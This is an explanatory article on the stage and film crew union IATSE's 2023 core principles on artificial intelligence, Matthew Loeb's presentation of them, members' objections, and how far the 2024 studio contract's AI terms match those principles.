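# IATSE's 2023 Core Principles on Artificial Intelligence under Matthew Loeb

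## What are the principles, and what does each one say?

The International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees (IATSE) is the main union of film, television and stage crews in the United States and Canada. On July 5, 2023, it released eight numbered principles on artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning, the technique most current AI systems use to learn patterns from data. IATSE's *Core Principles for Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technology* (2023) is about 800 words long and combines a work plan for the union with demands on employers and lawmakers.

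### The union and its contracts

Stagehands from eleven cities founded the union in New York in 1893, according to IATSE's *About Us*. By 2023 it represented more than 170,000 people, including stagehands, camera crews, editors, art directors, make-up artists and broadcast technicians. They belong to more than 360 branches, called locals, each of which represents particular crafts or a particular area. Local 800, for example, is the Art Directors Guild. A local elects its own officers, writes its own constitution and negotiates contracts. The parent body, called the International, coordinates nationwide agreements, trains members and lobbies governments. Matthew Loeb has been its president since 2008.

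In film and television, IATSE negotiates with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios and streaming companies. AMPTP dates from 1982 and now negotiates for 300 production entities, according to its *Members, History, and Mission*. Its main contract with IATSE is the Basic Agreement, which covers roughly 50,000 workers in 13 West Coast locals. A companion contract, the Area Standards Agreement, covers around 20,000 more in 23 locals elsewhere in the country (both figures are from IATSE's *Negotiations Update* (2024)).

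In July 2023 the Basic Agreement still had a year to run, to July 31, 2024. Hollywood's screenwriters had been on strike since early May, chiefly over pay, but AI was also one of the leading reasons, as Coyle reported in *A.I. is one of the main reasons that Hollywood writers are on strike* (2023). The Writers Guild had proposed rules on the use of AI to write or rewrite scripts. Time reported that the AMPTP rejected them and offered annual meetings about technology instead. IATSE published its principles during this strike, about eight months before it had to present its own proposals to the studios.

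### The eight principles

The trade site Cartoon Brew, in *IATSE Doing Damage Control After Launching Controversial AI Learning Series*, counted ten principles. There are eight.

In principle 1, "Comprehensive Approach", IATSE warns that AI "threatens to fundamentally alter employers' business models and disrupt IATSE members' livelihoods". The union says it will respond through research, collaboration, education, political and legislative advocacy, organising and collective bargaining, each of which has its own principle later in the document. It asks nothing of anyone outside the union in this first principle. The list leaves out job security and jurisdiction, the subject of principle 6, although they are the purpose of most of the other work.

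The second principle is research, on which IATSE makes fairly specific commitments. It promises to find out how members and employers use AI tools now, what the tools can and cannot do, and what they will probably be able to do later. It promises "clear definitions" of the various things called AI, so that laws and contracts are enforceable. It also says it will "urgently" identify the crafts and locals most at risk in the immediate future. Much of this work falls to the IATSE Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Loeb had announced in May. The commission is also to consider how contracts, legislation and training could spread the gains from higher productivity fairly.

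The promise of definitions matters because a contract clause on "AI" with no definition might cover ordinary tools that crews had used for years, or an employer might argue that it covered nothing in particular. Coyle noted that film-makers had already used AI to make actors look younger and to remove swear words from finished scenes. IATSE set no date for any of the research and did not promise to publish it.

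Principle 3, "Collaboration with Partners and Stakeholders", names allied unions, copyright groups and outside experts as partners, but not employers. IATSE lists the Technology Institute and the professional employees' department of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions. It also lists UNI MEI, the media and entertainment section of a global union federation, the British union BECTU, the Copyright Alliance, and the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creators' groups and rights holders. More partners can be added. IATSE includes partners abroad because the technology is widely distributed and the companies are multinational. In *Building Solidarity*, an article for the magazine of the sound and video engineers' Local 695, Delhauer explained the principle to members as a way to build solidarity among "labor advocates". The principle does not offer the studios a joint role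 in designing AI policy, and dealings with them come under principle 8.

IATSE is most welcoming toward new technology in its principle on education. "We will embrace new technologies," it writes, and it points to 130 years in which members adapted to new equipment and often invented it. It also asserts that members have a right to "adequate training and upskilling opportunities" when AI changes their work, but it does not say who must honour that right. The only training providers it mentions are its own Education and Training Department and the IATSE Training Trust Fund. It leaves open whether employers should pay for the courses or give people working time to take them. On the day it released the principles, IATSE also announced a set of online video courses on the basics of AI, free to members through LinkedIn Learning accounts that the trust fund provides.

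Principle 5 calls AI a catalyst for organising, which means signing up workers who have no union contract and winning one for them. It commits IATSE to organising entertainment workers "in new related job classifications". A job classification is the craft category under which a contract covers a person, so a new kind of job can easily fall outside every existing category. For example, a studio might hire people to generate and correct images with AI and give them a title that no contract lists. They may do much of what illustrators did before, without union pay or benefits. Delhauer saw the opportunity as well as the danger, and mentioned virtual and augmented reality as fields where new jobs might appear.

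Principle 6 addresses the same danger for people who already have a contract. Under it, those whose jobs use AI should have the same rights and protections as those whose jobs never did. Employers must not use new technology as an excuse to erode conditions or as a way "to circumvent the union altogether". AI should complement members' work and "should not lead to job losses".

The heading of this principle includes the phrase "Union Jurisdiction", which the union does not explain. Jurisdiction is the work that a union contract reserves for the workers it covers. Concept design for a film, for instance, belongs to the Art Directors Guild. If a producer types a description into an image generator and hands the result to the set builders, guild members lose that work, even though nobody has been underpaid or dismissed. A union that claims jurisdiction is saying that its members should do the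 work, whatever tool is used. IATSE took that position a year later, when a union insider told TheWrap, for *These IATSE Artists Are Voting 'No' on Their Next Contract*, that only a guild member may operate a studio's AI system for concept design.

IATSE wrote that AI "should" not cause job losses and committed itself to "continuing to advocate" for job security, but it did not say it would withdraw its acceptance of AI if members lost jobs. Hannan (2026), in *AI & the Film Industry*, makes the condition firmer than IATSE did, reading the principles as an embrace of AI as a tool for members so long as no member loses a job because of it.

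With principle 7 the addressee changes to lawmakers. IATSE promises to represent crews in policymaking, with a focus on strong copyright and intellectual property law, and lists the policies it will seek:

- fair pay for entertainment workers when somebody uses their work to train AI systems, or to develop or generate new works with them
- priority for the people in the creative process, and protection of intellectual property owners from theft
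- more transparency about the use of AI
- no legal loopholes for individuals, companies or organisations to exploit

The first of these is a demand about members' past work. Delhauer's summary for Local 695 instead describes it as a demand for pay for workers who use AI, which is a different issue and closer to principle 6.

IATSE also endorses, as a member, the principles of the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that launched on March 16, 2023 with more than 40 groups. The list of founding members in Human Artistry Campaign (2023) does not name IATSE, but it includes the AFL-CIO and its professional employees' department, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and trade bodies such as the Recording Industry Association of America. The campaign has seven principles. The first is that technology has long helped human expression and that AI "will be no different", which is close to IATSE's tone. Others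 are stricter than anything IATSE wrote for itself. Under these, AI developers must get permission and a licence before they train on copyrighted work, governments must not create new copyright exemptions for them, and copyright should protect only what humans create. The campaign also wants full records of training material and labels on content that AI alone produced.

In its own list, IATSE asks for payment when members' work is used to train AI, but doesn't mention their consent. Consent comes in only through the endorsement, where permission is largely for copyright owners to give. The copyright owner of a studio film is normally the studio, not the art director or the costume designer. Crews and copyright owners both want to stop outside companies from copying a film without permission, but their interests are less clearly aligned when the owner trains a model on its own archive.

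### Collective bargaining and the law

Principle 8 is the first to address employers. IATSE commits to negotiating AI provisions into future contracts and demands that employers be open about their use of AI, even where no law requires it. It also promises to protect members' privacy and to hold AI applications to high ethical standards, "including non-discrimination and fairness". Privacy had come up at a White House meeting of union leaders on June 30, which IATSE's political director attended. Participants discussed employers' use of AI to track performance, and Delhauer wrote that such systems had flagged problems where none existed.

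The union bases all this on the legal claim that "the impact of AI on work conditions and roles" is a mandatory subject of bargaining. If either the union or the employer asks to negotiate a mandatory subject, the other must do so. Wages and hours are the standard examples. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces federal law on private-sector bargaining, describes this duty in *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*. With a few exceptions, an employer may not change terms covered by a mandatory subject until the two sides have agreed or reached an impasse. Either side may also raise other lawful subjects, called "permissive" subjects, but neither may hold up a deal over them.

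Employers have a duty to negotiate, but they don't have to make concessions. NLRB's *Collective bargaining rights* explains that if talks reach an impasse, an employer may impose the terms it had already offered. Doing so could lead to a strike, which would be costly for the employer.

The extent of the duty to bargain over AI is less clear than IATSE's sentence suggests. In *Fibreboard* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer should have bargained before replacing its unionised maintenance workers with a contractor's staff to save money. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), it held that a company need not bargain over a decision to close part of its business. The NLRB now tells employers that they may change the "scope and direction" of an enterprise without bargaining over the change itself, but must still bargain over its effects on employees. It adds that distinguishing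 such changes from decisions that do require bargaining "may present a difficult legal question".

A studio that used an image generator to get the same storyboards for less money would look much like the employer in *Fibreboard*. One that started making an entirely new kind of programme with AI would have a better case for calling this a change of direction. Many real decisions will mix the two motives. The closest precedent involves film projectionists, an old IATSE craft. Their employer said that new technology had made their jobs unnecessary, but it had laid them off years after installing the machines, and a federal appeals court concluded that it had simply wanted to cut labour costs. More than two years after IATSE published the principles, the NLRB had not ruled on a layoff caused by AI.

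In principle 8, IATSE claims a right to bargain over the *impact* of AI, which the law largely supports. Whether a union has the same right over every decision to adopt AI is unsettled. The narrower right gives a union less influence, because effects bargaining typically begins after the employer has decided, when the union may be discussing severance and retraining. This is one reason to write the rules into a contract beforehand.

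The demand for transparency also has some basis in law. An employer commits an unfair labour practice by refusing to give a union information relevant to bargaining or to members' working conditions. A union can use that rule to ask which AI tools a production uses, but it has to know enough to ask, and the employer can dispute what is relevant. A clause requiring disclosure would avoid both problems. The same NLRB guidance explains the phrase "future contracts". An employer may decline to discuss changes to the terms of a contract still in force, so IATSE could not oblige the studios to reopen the Basic Agreement in July 2023.

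IATSE calls bargaining "the primary way" to avoid waiting for legislation, which "could take years or may never come at all", whereas the date of the next negotiation was known. The writers' strike ended in September after 148 days, with what Fortune (2023) described as significant guardrails on AI. In March 2026, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, also called bargaining the "fastest and most effective way" to regulate the technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026). He was in the middle of contract talks and had an interest in saying so, but the timing of the writers' deal does support the point about speed.

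Bargaining, however fast, binds only the companies that sign the contract. An AI developer that trains a model on finished films employs no grips or costume designers and has no contract with IATSE, so IATSE has to seek payment from that developer through legislatures or courts. This is why the request for training pay appears under principle 7.

### Commitments that can be checked, and what is missing

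Several of the commitments are definite enough for a later reader to find out whether anything came of them.

| Commitment | Principle | Who has to act | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the types of AI | 2 | IATSE | Definitions in a contract, a bill or a union document |
| Identify the crafts and locals most at risk | 2 | IATSE | A list or ranking |
| Organise new kinds of jobs | 5 | IATSE | New classifications or workplaces under contract |
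| Pay workers when their work trains AI | 7 | Lawmakers | A law that gives crews a right to payment |
| Negotiate AI provisions | 8 | IATSE and employers | Clauses in ratified contracts |
| Disclose the use of AI | 8 | Employers | A duty to tell the union, and a record of compliance |

The statement that AI "should not lead to job losses" is an aspiration, and IATSE attached no number, baseline or penalty to it. Employment figures alone could not show whether it had been met. Hannan reports that Los Angeles County has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, but does not estimate how much of that loss AI caused, and the period includes the long strikes of 2023. The hopes for an equitable share of productivity gains and for the "highest ethical standards" are just as hard to test, since both sides of a negotiation could claim to have met them.

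IATSE did not ask for a ban on AI, in general or for any particular task. The writers had tried to keep AI out of drafting and rewriting scripts, but IATSE sought no similar limit for design, editing or camera work. It also did not ask for minimum crew sizes, which Hannan considers the most meaningful protection against job loss and urges the union to demand in 2027.

IATSE also claimed no right for members to refuse AI. An illustrator whose employer tells them to use an image generator could cite the principles to seek training and the same pay and protections as before, but not to refuse. The promise to negotiate "provisions that address AI" is broad enough that IATSE could have sought such a right in later negotiations.

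## How did Loeb present the principles, and how did members respond?

On May 11, 2023, nine days after the writers' strike began, Loeb announced the IATSE Commission on Artificial Intelligence. He compared AI to the arrival of sound and colour in film, and called the commission "part of our commitment to embracing new technologies". He promised the union would give members the skills they needed and put their well-being first during the change.

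That summer, union officers gave the executive board a longer version of this history, adding television, computer control of concert sound and lighting, and the move from film to videotape and then to digital. They said IATSE had grown through all of it. But a union can grow while one of its crafts dies out, so Loeb's comparison was more reassuring for the union as a whole than for any particular illustrator. Sound put thousands of cinema musicians out of work, although they belonged to another union, and digital projectors later left little need for IATSE's own projectionists.

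### What the commission reported

IATSE (2023) announced that the commission would conduct a "comprehensive study" of AI, especially how it might reshape jobs in the union's jurisdiction. The commission would include representatives from across the crafts and experts from universities and the technology industry. It was to report its findings and recommendations to the executive board at the end of July, less than three months later.

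The board met in Chicago from July 31 to August 4. IATSE (2023) published the minutes in the third-quarter issue of its *Official Bulletin*, where the commission's progress report fills about a page. The commission had met several times and decided that it needed expert help. It had approached MIT, which replied that its structure did not suit the union's needs, and Stanford, which had not yet answered. Commission members had attended meetings on AI at the White House, the AFL-CIO and a global union federation. The minutes contain no findings about any craft and no recommendations on contracts, laws or training. The commission may have given the board a fuller report in private, but the published record contains no sign of one.

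Eleven people presented the report, all union officers, department directors or the union's general counsel. Loeb told the board that the commission would expand to include people from the crafts and bring in academics, so the broad membership he had announced in May was still a plan in August. On December 4, 2026, IATSE (2026) announced a partnership with the Mozilla Foundation, a technology non-profit, to study AI's effects on entertainment workers.

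The commission did finish the core principles before its deadline. It released them eight weeks after Loeb announced the commission, before it had found a research partner. According to the minutes, the principles were to guide the commission's work, and it kept them general so that they could apply to various new technologies in every part of the industry. This explains much of their vagueness about particular crafts. The commission wrote them before it had identified the jobs most at risk.

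### The dispute over "Artificial Intelligence 101"

Loeb said in IATSE's July 5 press release that "With AI, the stakes for IATSE members in all crafts is high" and that the union's efforts were "already well underway". Members had started complaining about one of those efforts two days earlier.

On July 3 the union had announced on Twitter a list of online courses called "Artificial Intelligence 101". Cartoon Brew reported that complaints flooded the union's social media pages, many of them about the choice of speakers. The five speakers Cartoon Brew named included a machine-learning lead at the software company Voiceflow, a consultant at the AI company Cohere and a vice-president who worked on AI products at LinkedIn, which hosts the courses. Some lessons taught people how to use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and the course descriptions mentioned ChatGPT,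 Midjourney and Dall-E.

Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who was then suing Midjourney and other makers of image generators, wrote that she was "all about educating membership", but wanted members to learn how the technology works, how it depends on "the theft of creative labor" and what it could do to workers. By her count, only two of the 13 panels had speakers who were not personally invested in AI companies. Engineers at such companies are well placed to explain how a model works, but less clearly qualified to judge whether it was right to train the model on artists' pictures or to advise illustrators on what to do if a studio starts using it.

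Joey Clift, a member of the Animation Guild, called it "gross" that the parent union was "so pro AI" when, he said, AI was already replacing animation workers. He added that he would vote out IATSE's leaders if the union did not care about those workers.

The union answered on July 5. "We aren't pro-AI," it wrote, adding that it had a duty to educate members about the technology so that they could understand its effects together. It said it had not made or commissioned any of the videos. Its staff had picked existing courses from LinkedIn's library, and it was preparing its own. It told people who accused it of ignoring artists that many tools sold as AI don't generate anything, such as software that removes noise from a recording, sharpens an image or isolates a voice.

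It also wrote that it had "clearly stated our opposition to generative AI & stealing by it in the document". This overstates the principles, which object to theft and to unpaid use of members' work, but not to generative AI as such.

The examples in the union's reply also show that AI looked different from one craft to another. Sound crews can use it to remove noise and isolate voices, but they still have to record and mix the sound. Their Hollywood branch, IATSE Local 695, recommended the same course list to its members as part of the union's efforts to embrace the technology. Image generators, by contrast, produce the images that studios pay illustrators to make.

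The Animation Guild, IATSE Local 839, kept some distance from its parent. When Cartoon Brew asked whether it agreed with IATSE's position, the guild did not answer directly. It said in a statement that it had set up its own AI task force in May, separate from the commission, and was committed to "safeguarding human artistry". The guild's *AI and Animation* explains that the task force had to report its findings to the membership, whereas IATSE's commission reported to the executive board. Late in 2023 the guild and three partners, including the Human Artistry Campaign, also commissioned a survey of 300 senior entertainment executives about generative AI's effect on jobs.

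It is hard to say how many members shared these objections, because Cartoon Brew quoted two posts without counting the rest, and people who are content with a course list rarely write to say so. The Hollywood Reporter's *IATSE Reckons With AI* (2023) reports that the principles themselves also "set off a debate among union members", who were considering how they already encountered AI in their daily work and what to do about it. The union kept the course list, and IATSE's *Artificial Intelligence 101 LinkedIn Learning Path* (2025) has three parts, on understanding AI, responsible AI and using AI.

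### Loeb's case before the 2024 talks

Loeb was blunter when he wrote to members in the same issue of the *Official Bulletin*, while the writers and actors were both on strike. He told them that AI would affect "scores of IATSE crafts" and that the union had to protect its jurisdiction through a "human based approach" that put members' careers first. He said they would not be "devalued and replaced in the interests of more corporate profits". Yet at the board meeting a few weeks earlier, he had talked about how AI might enhance the crafts' work.

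Loeb was also prepared to talk about striking. In early 2024, he joined a panel of Hollywood union leaders at CES, the consumer technology fair. TVNewsCheck's *IATSE President Matthew Loeb Says Guild Is Willing to Strike If Needed* quotes him as saying that "nothing's off the table".

The fullest account of Loeb's views on AI from this period is a Variety interview from February 2024, shortly before the talks opened. Maddaus, in *IATSE Chief Matthew Loeb Talks Strike Threat, AI and Union Priorities*, asked whether AI was a threat to members. "I wouldn't use the word threat," Loeb said. "They see it as a challenge." He hoped that AI would create some new jobs and relieve some of the daily pressure on crews. He agreed that it would be a tool, provided the union negotiated its use from a "human-based approach". He said the crafts should control whatever their work had produced until then, which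 is in practice the jurisdiction claim in principle 6.

Maddaus also asked whether IATSE wanted consent and payment, as the actors had. Loeb said its issues were different. Crews do not get extra pay for licensing or copyright, and the union's main worry was "erosion or potential erosion of our craft". Pay for training AI on members' work, which IATSE had asked lawmakers for in principle 7, did not come up as a demand on the studios. He wanted the studios to agree to "umbrella protection", a uniform set of terms for everyone from carpenters to editors.

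On March 3, the day before the talks began, IATSE held a rally in Los Angeles with the Teamsters and other craft unions. Loeb told the crowd, "We want some of the spoils of artificial intelligence." Maddaus quoted the line in Variety on April 3, 2024, and Craig (2024) reproduced the opening of that article in *Today's AFL-CIO Press Clips*. Variety's headline shortened the quote to "We Want the Spoils", which sounds greedier than what Loeb said. In a longer excerpt printed by California Globe (2024), Loeb said that any gain in efficiency had to "take the pressure off our jobs", so that people could spend time with their families and "not have to work 80-hour weeks".

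Loeb's position had hardly changed by the time of the speech. He was already talking about embracing new technology in May 2023, the same month that the writers, who belong to a different union, called AI an existential threat. Maddaus nevertheless presented the speech as a sign that the mood in Hollywood unions had changed since the writers' warning.

Loeb did not explain how crews would get their share. Most crew members are paid by the hour or the day, and the studios' payments into their health and pension plans depend partly on hours worked. If AI lets a crew finish sooner, its members gain free time but lose wages and contributions unless the rates go up. In *Will AI upend white collar work*, a 2024 New York Times article reprinted by Artdaily, an editor named Moore feared that AI could assemble a credible first cut of a show and eliminate a third of editors' workdays. Picture editors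 usually earn $125,000 to $200,000 a year, according to the article, so they would lose about $42,000 to $67,000 at current rates. The promise of shorter weeks would also have meant little to some of the demonstrators at the rally, who had not worked since the previous summer, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported.

### Was AI a threat or a challenge?

Loeb's demands hardly changed, but his tone did. In the principles, the newsletter and the interview, the union accepts AI as a tool and insists on negotiating how employers use it. Loeb was harsher when he wrote to members and milder when he spoke to the trade press just before bargaining. He also appeared to contradict his own union when he declined to use the word "threatens", seven months after the first principle stated that AI "threatens" to disrupt members' livelihoods.

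There were good reasons for the mild version. In a statement to the US Senate in November 2023, Vanessa Holtgrewe, of the union's film and television department, said that its members worked in at least 80 craft classifications, which made the effects of AI hard to describe in full. If a negotiator calls AI a threat to all of them, the studios can point to sound mixers who use it happily. Such a claim also raises expectations of a ban, which the writers had failed to get for scripts and which many IATSE members would not have wanted. A rule against generated concept art would not help a carpenter, but some terms can apply to every craft, such as notice before an employer brings in a new system, or training for the people who have to use it.

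Uniform terms are weakest where the crafts differ most, and the union could have been more specific about that. In 2023 a committee of the Editors Guild, another IATSE local, gave its members a report on the threats and opportunities that new technology held for each of their job classifications, which the commission had promised to do for the whole union. CineMontage's *Facing the Future* describes the outlook as "dire" in some cases. The committee listed duties of loggers and transcribers that AI could already copy, though with some mistakes.

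Illustrators could still get extra rules on top of the umbrella protection. Under the Basic Agreement, each local also negotiates over problems specific to its craft. The locals had skipped this in 2021 because of the pandemic, and Loeb told Maddaus that the studios must take it seriously this time. The umbrella protection mattered less for animators because the Animation Guild has its own contract with the AMPTP. By the time the guild's talks opened in August 2024, the phrase Loeb had avoided was in a Variety headline, *‘Existential Threat’ of AI Central to Animation Guild Negotiations* (2024).

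Loeb's stance, then, was a reasonable bargaining position, but "They see it as a challenge" understated members' concern. Clift had said publicly that AI was already taking animators' jobs, and in a dozen interviews for the New York Times article, almost all the editors and other craftspeople feared that it had begun to displace them or soon would. Loeb could have told Variety that the danger was severe for some crafts and slight for others, and still asked for one clause to cover them all. In July 2024, some of the Art Directors Guild's illustrators and designers were voting against the new contract because of its AI terms, TheWrap reported.

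## How much of the principles reached the 2024 studio contract?

IATSE and the studios agreed on a new Basic Agreement in June 2024, and its AI terms took effect on August 4. The signed *Basic Agreement of 2024* between IATSE and the AMPTP sets out these terms in Article L, a new article of about five pages, and in a sideletter, a supplementary agreement written as a letter from the AMPTP to Loeb. IATSE obtained the negotiated AI rules it had promised in principle 8 to seek, and terms that match parts of principles 2, 4 and 6. It also accepted that studios may use AI throughout film production and may require crew members to use it.

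Neither text cites the principles. IATSE had committed to negotiating over AI and did so, but many of the matches show only that the contract agrees with the principles, not that it drew on them. Consent to scanning, for example, resembles a right actors won in 2023.

| Principle | What the contract provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2: clear definitions | Definitions of AI System, machine learning, generative AI and deep learning | Studios may keep using "traditional AI" as before |
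| 4: training | A joint committee to set up courses | No funding terms |
| 6: same rights for people who use AI | Union terms continue for employees whom a studio assigns to use AI | Studios may require them to use it |
| 6: no job losses | Studios may not require prompts that displace a covered employee | No definition of displacement, no minimum crew size |
| 7: pay for training data | Nothing | IATSE addressed this demand to lawmakers |
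| 8: transparency | Quarterly meetings with each company, copies of its written AI policies | At most eight union representatives, who must sign confidentiality agreements |
| 8: privacy | Consent before a studio scans a person's appearance or voice | Does not extend to designs or other work |
| 8: non-discrimination | Bias as a possible topic at meetings | No standard that studios must meet |
| 8: bargaining over AI's impact | A duty to negotiate if the union asks | Exemption for trials |

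### Using AI at work

Under Article L, a producer may use new technology "in connection with creative elements" and may require employees to use any AI System or its output. The article gives a storyboard artist no right to refuse if their employer tells them to use an image generator. The artist may ask for a consultation, but the producer has to hold one only if "the requirements of production allow time", and the producer still makes the decision.

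An artist who wants to use AI may need the producer's consent. The producer can also reject the results, for instance because copyright law might not protect them. If the producer agrees to use the artist's own AI System, the two must negotiate "reasonable reimbursement". IATSE's summary for members (2024) calls this a "kit rental fee", like the money crew members receive for bringing their own equipment. Article L doesn't use that phrase or set a rate.

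In return, employees assigned to use AI stay under the union contract while they do that work. A studio therefore cannot take an illustrator off union pay and benefits just because the job now consists of writing prompts. This provision is the closest match to principle 6.

The indemnity is another real gain, although IATSE had not asked for one in the principles. If an AI-generated design leads to a lawsuit, the producer must pay for the employee's legal defence and any liability. The employee loses this protection by acting with gross negligence, breaking the producer's stated policies or failing to disclose the use of AI. Without the indemnity, employees who have to use a system they did not choose would carry a risk they could hardly assess.

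The definitions apply to any technology that fits them, so a studio cannot avoid Article L by renaming its image generator. But studios may continue their "historical practices" with older digital tools, including visual effects and sound effects software. This suits a sound editor who has used software to remove noise for years, but it may cause disputes when a software company adds a generative feature to an old effects program.

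The two sides agreed that training courses are the "preferred method" of addressing the impact of new technology. Their committee was to meet within 90 days of ratification and plan courses in operating AI Systems or moving to another craft. In place of funding terms, the contract has a bracketed note that reads "Discussion of funding mechanism for training through IATTF and CSATF", which are two industry training funds. The same note was in the negotiators' July 2024 draft for crews outside Los Angeles, and it was still in the Basic Agreement when Loeb signed it on November 3, 2025. The signed contract, like the principles, leaves open who should pay for training.

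### What studios must tell the union

Each company must meet with IATSE every quarter if the union asks. At these meetings, the company must identify the "significant emerging technologies" with AI that it uses or intends to use and that may affect covered workers. This partly provides the openness IATSE demanded in principle 8, since the union no longer has to guess which systems to ask about.

IATSE may send no more than eight people to a meeting, all from the crafts that the agenda concerns, so the 13 West Coast locals could not all have a seat even if a system affected every craft. Each representative must sign a confidentiality agreement covering what the company discloses. Depending on the agreement's wording, a representative might learn that a studio plans to generate its concept art with AI and be unable to warn the illustrators.

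Industry-wide meetings take place at least twice a year at the union's request, but the studios need to discuss only information that is already public. Both kinds of meeting can cover topics including lost jobs, retraining, bias and the safety of robots and driverless vehicles on set. During the ratification vote, members pressed Loeb and other leaders about AI at an online town hall that lasted nearly three hours, and the regular meetings were a prominent topic, according to Italy Meets Hollywood's *IATSE Members Press Leaders on AI Deal Terms*.

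The rules for scanning are stricter. A studio must describe the intended use, show the union the consent form in advance and get a separate signature or initials from the employee. It cannot make consent a condition of employment, and the form must say so. The actors' 2023 contract lacked that last safeguard, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *What's in the new IATSE deal?* (2024).

A set designer's drawings have no similar protection. Article L does not require a studio to get consent or pay when it uses work to train AI. The phrase "training data" appears only in the definition of machine learning.

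### Effects bargaining and enforcement

The sideletter concerns effects bargaining, which is negotiation over how a management decision affects workers. In it, the AMPTP and IATSE acknowledged that studios have the right to use AI, but must bargain over its impact on covered workers if the union asks, "as required by law".

If a studio decides to let an AI System assemble the first cut of a series, IATSE cannot use the sideletter to overturn that decision. It can ask to negotiate over what happens to the assistant editors, and might propose advance notice, transfers to other productions or severance pay. The studio can refuse these proposals.

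IATSE gained little here beyond the duty federal law already imposed, because the sentence includes the words "as required by law". But without the sentence, a studio could have argued that the union had given up effects bargaining when it accepted the use of AI in Article L.

The sideletter's more concrete benefit concerns "Technological Change" clauses, which many locals already had. According to *IATSE Agreement Clears the Way to Use Artificial Intelligence as a Tool*, IATSE contracts provided severance pay and retraining for members who lost their jobs to such change. The studios agreed to apply the clauses to AI in locals that had lacked them, so workers there can rely on existing terms instead of waiting for the union to negotiate new ones.

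Studios may test an AI System under working conditions without triggering these clauses or the sideletter's duty to negotiate. Testing must be the primary purpose and the use must be temporary, but the sideletter sets no maximum length. In its summary, IATSE told members that the duty to negotiate had "very limited exceptions". That description is fair for a trial of a few days but much less so for one that lasts a whole season.

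IATSE can take a breach of Article L to arbitration. The arbitrator may award compensation but may not prohibit or restrict the use of any AI System or its output. A studio that broke the rule on prompts could therefore pay the displaced worker and keep using the system.

The companion Area Standards Agreement has almost the same AI article (IATSE memorandum of agreement, 2024). Its sideletter includes the duty to negotiate and the exemption for trials, but not the extension of the technological change clauses.

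### Ten illustrators or two

Phil Saunders, a concept designer who worked on Iron Man's suits, told TheWrap that a job that would normally have taken ten illustrators three months now takes two illustrators three weeks. His example tests the protection against job loss. If three months is 13 weeks, the paid work falls from 130 weeks to 6, a drop of about 95%. At 40 hours a week, the hours on which the studio owes health contributions fall from 5,200 to 240.

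The relevant clause forbids a producer from requiring an employee to "provide prompts furnished by the employee" in covered work "in a manner that results in the displacement of any covered employee". The contract does not define displacement. If the studio never hired the other eight illustrators, it probably did not break this rule, because they had no job on that film to lose. Saunders called the clause unenforceable because the Art Directors Guild has no minimum staffing requirement, so it cannot point to ten as the number the studio should have hired.

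IATSE could argue, though, that displacement means more than dismissal in the middle of a job. Film crews usually move from one production to the next, so under the narrower reading a studio could avoid the clause by hiring fewer people next time, and the clause would protect hardly anyone. An arbitrator might therefore listen to evidence that the same studio had hired ten illustrators for a similar film. The union would still have to show that the prompts, rather than a smaller budget or a simpler design, caused the difference, and identify the eight people who should be compensated. Its case would be much stronger if the studio had hired all ten and sent eight home after the other two started using AI.

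The wording is also a problem. In its summary, IATSE promised that employees would not have to provide prompts "in any manner" that displaced a colleague. The signed clause concerns prompts "furnished by the employee", which could mean prompts an illustrator has already written and the studio wants to reuse. On that reading, a studio cannot make an illustrator hand over prompts so that somebody else can do the job, but it may be free to order two illustrators to use the generator. If they use it willingly, the studio has not required them to do anything.

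The technological change clauses would probably not help the eight illustrators who were never hired either, since they had no job from which to claim severance. Under the sideletter, the union could ask to negotiate over the impact and propose a minimum number of illustrators, but the studio could refuse. Hannan argues that IATSE must make using AI as expensive as not using it, and considers continued union coverage a meaningful step toward that. Coverage keeps up the pay of the two illustrators who get the work, but most of the studio's saving comes from not hiring the other eight, so Hannan's other proposal, minimum staffing, fits this example better.

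The 2024 deal added a residual on high-budget streaming dramas that helps fund the health plan "independent of the volume of work", according to IATSE's summary. The union did not present this as an AI measure, but it would soften the loss to the plan if AI reduced the hours worked.

### The illustrators' objections and the vote

Saunders was one of several Art Directors Guild members who objected before the vote. Members of the guild's Set Designers Council circulated a memo recommending rejection, although IATSE's representatives said the guild had not authorised its official release. Eight council members from the illustrators' and matte artists' craft signed another memo. The set designers complained that actors could decide whether a studio could replicate them, while designers had no protection for their ways of designing, modelling and drawing.

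The 2024 contract looked weakest beside the screenwriters' 2023 contract, which bars studios from forcing writers to use AI or giving them AI-generated text as the source for an adaptation. Perkins Coie's *Why Studios Training AI on Artist Work Has Risks* also describes refusing generative AI as a right the writers had won. "We as designers don't have that," the industrial designer Matthew Cunningham told TheWrap.

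Zach Berger, lead creature designer on *Avatar: The Way of Water*, had served on the guild's AI task force and found none of its proposals in the deal. Three people who knew about the preparations told TheWrap that task forces in IATSE's locals had proposed terms similar to the writers', but none of them could say at what point the proposals were dropped. So some members had asked for more than IATSE did in the principles, which contain no right to refuse AI. The final contract was closer to the principles than to the task forces' proposals.

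The difference arose partly because the Writers Guild represents one profession, while IATSE needed terms that suited dozens. That does not explain why illustrators got no right of refusal in their own local's craft agreement.

Union insiders replied that "employee" in Article L means a member of the local that covers the work, and based on this they claimed that AI-assisted concept design belongs to the guild. They relied on the two sides' on-the-record statements during negotiations, which a union can use as evidence in a contract dispute. They also argued that the coverage clause would prevent a repeat of computer effects, where a large non-union workforce grew up before the union began to organise it.

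Saunders was unconvinced, saying "if it's not in the language, it doesn't exist". He expected producers to design much of a film with AI before they hired an art department. No sentence in Article L reserves AI-assisted concept design for guild members, but the two sides agreed to leave existing coverage unchanged, so the guild can still claim the work under its older jurisdiction. That claim looks strong if a studio gives an illustrator's assignment to a non-union prompt writer, but weaker if the producer makes a few images alone before production starts.

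He also doubted that training would help. He said that earlier software had been complex and had expanded his skills, but that his 11-year-old could type a prompt as well as he could. This is a fair criticism of courses that teach only prompting, but it applies less to the other half of the training plan, helping people move into different crafts.

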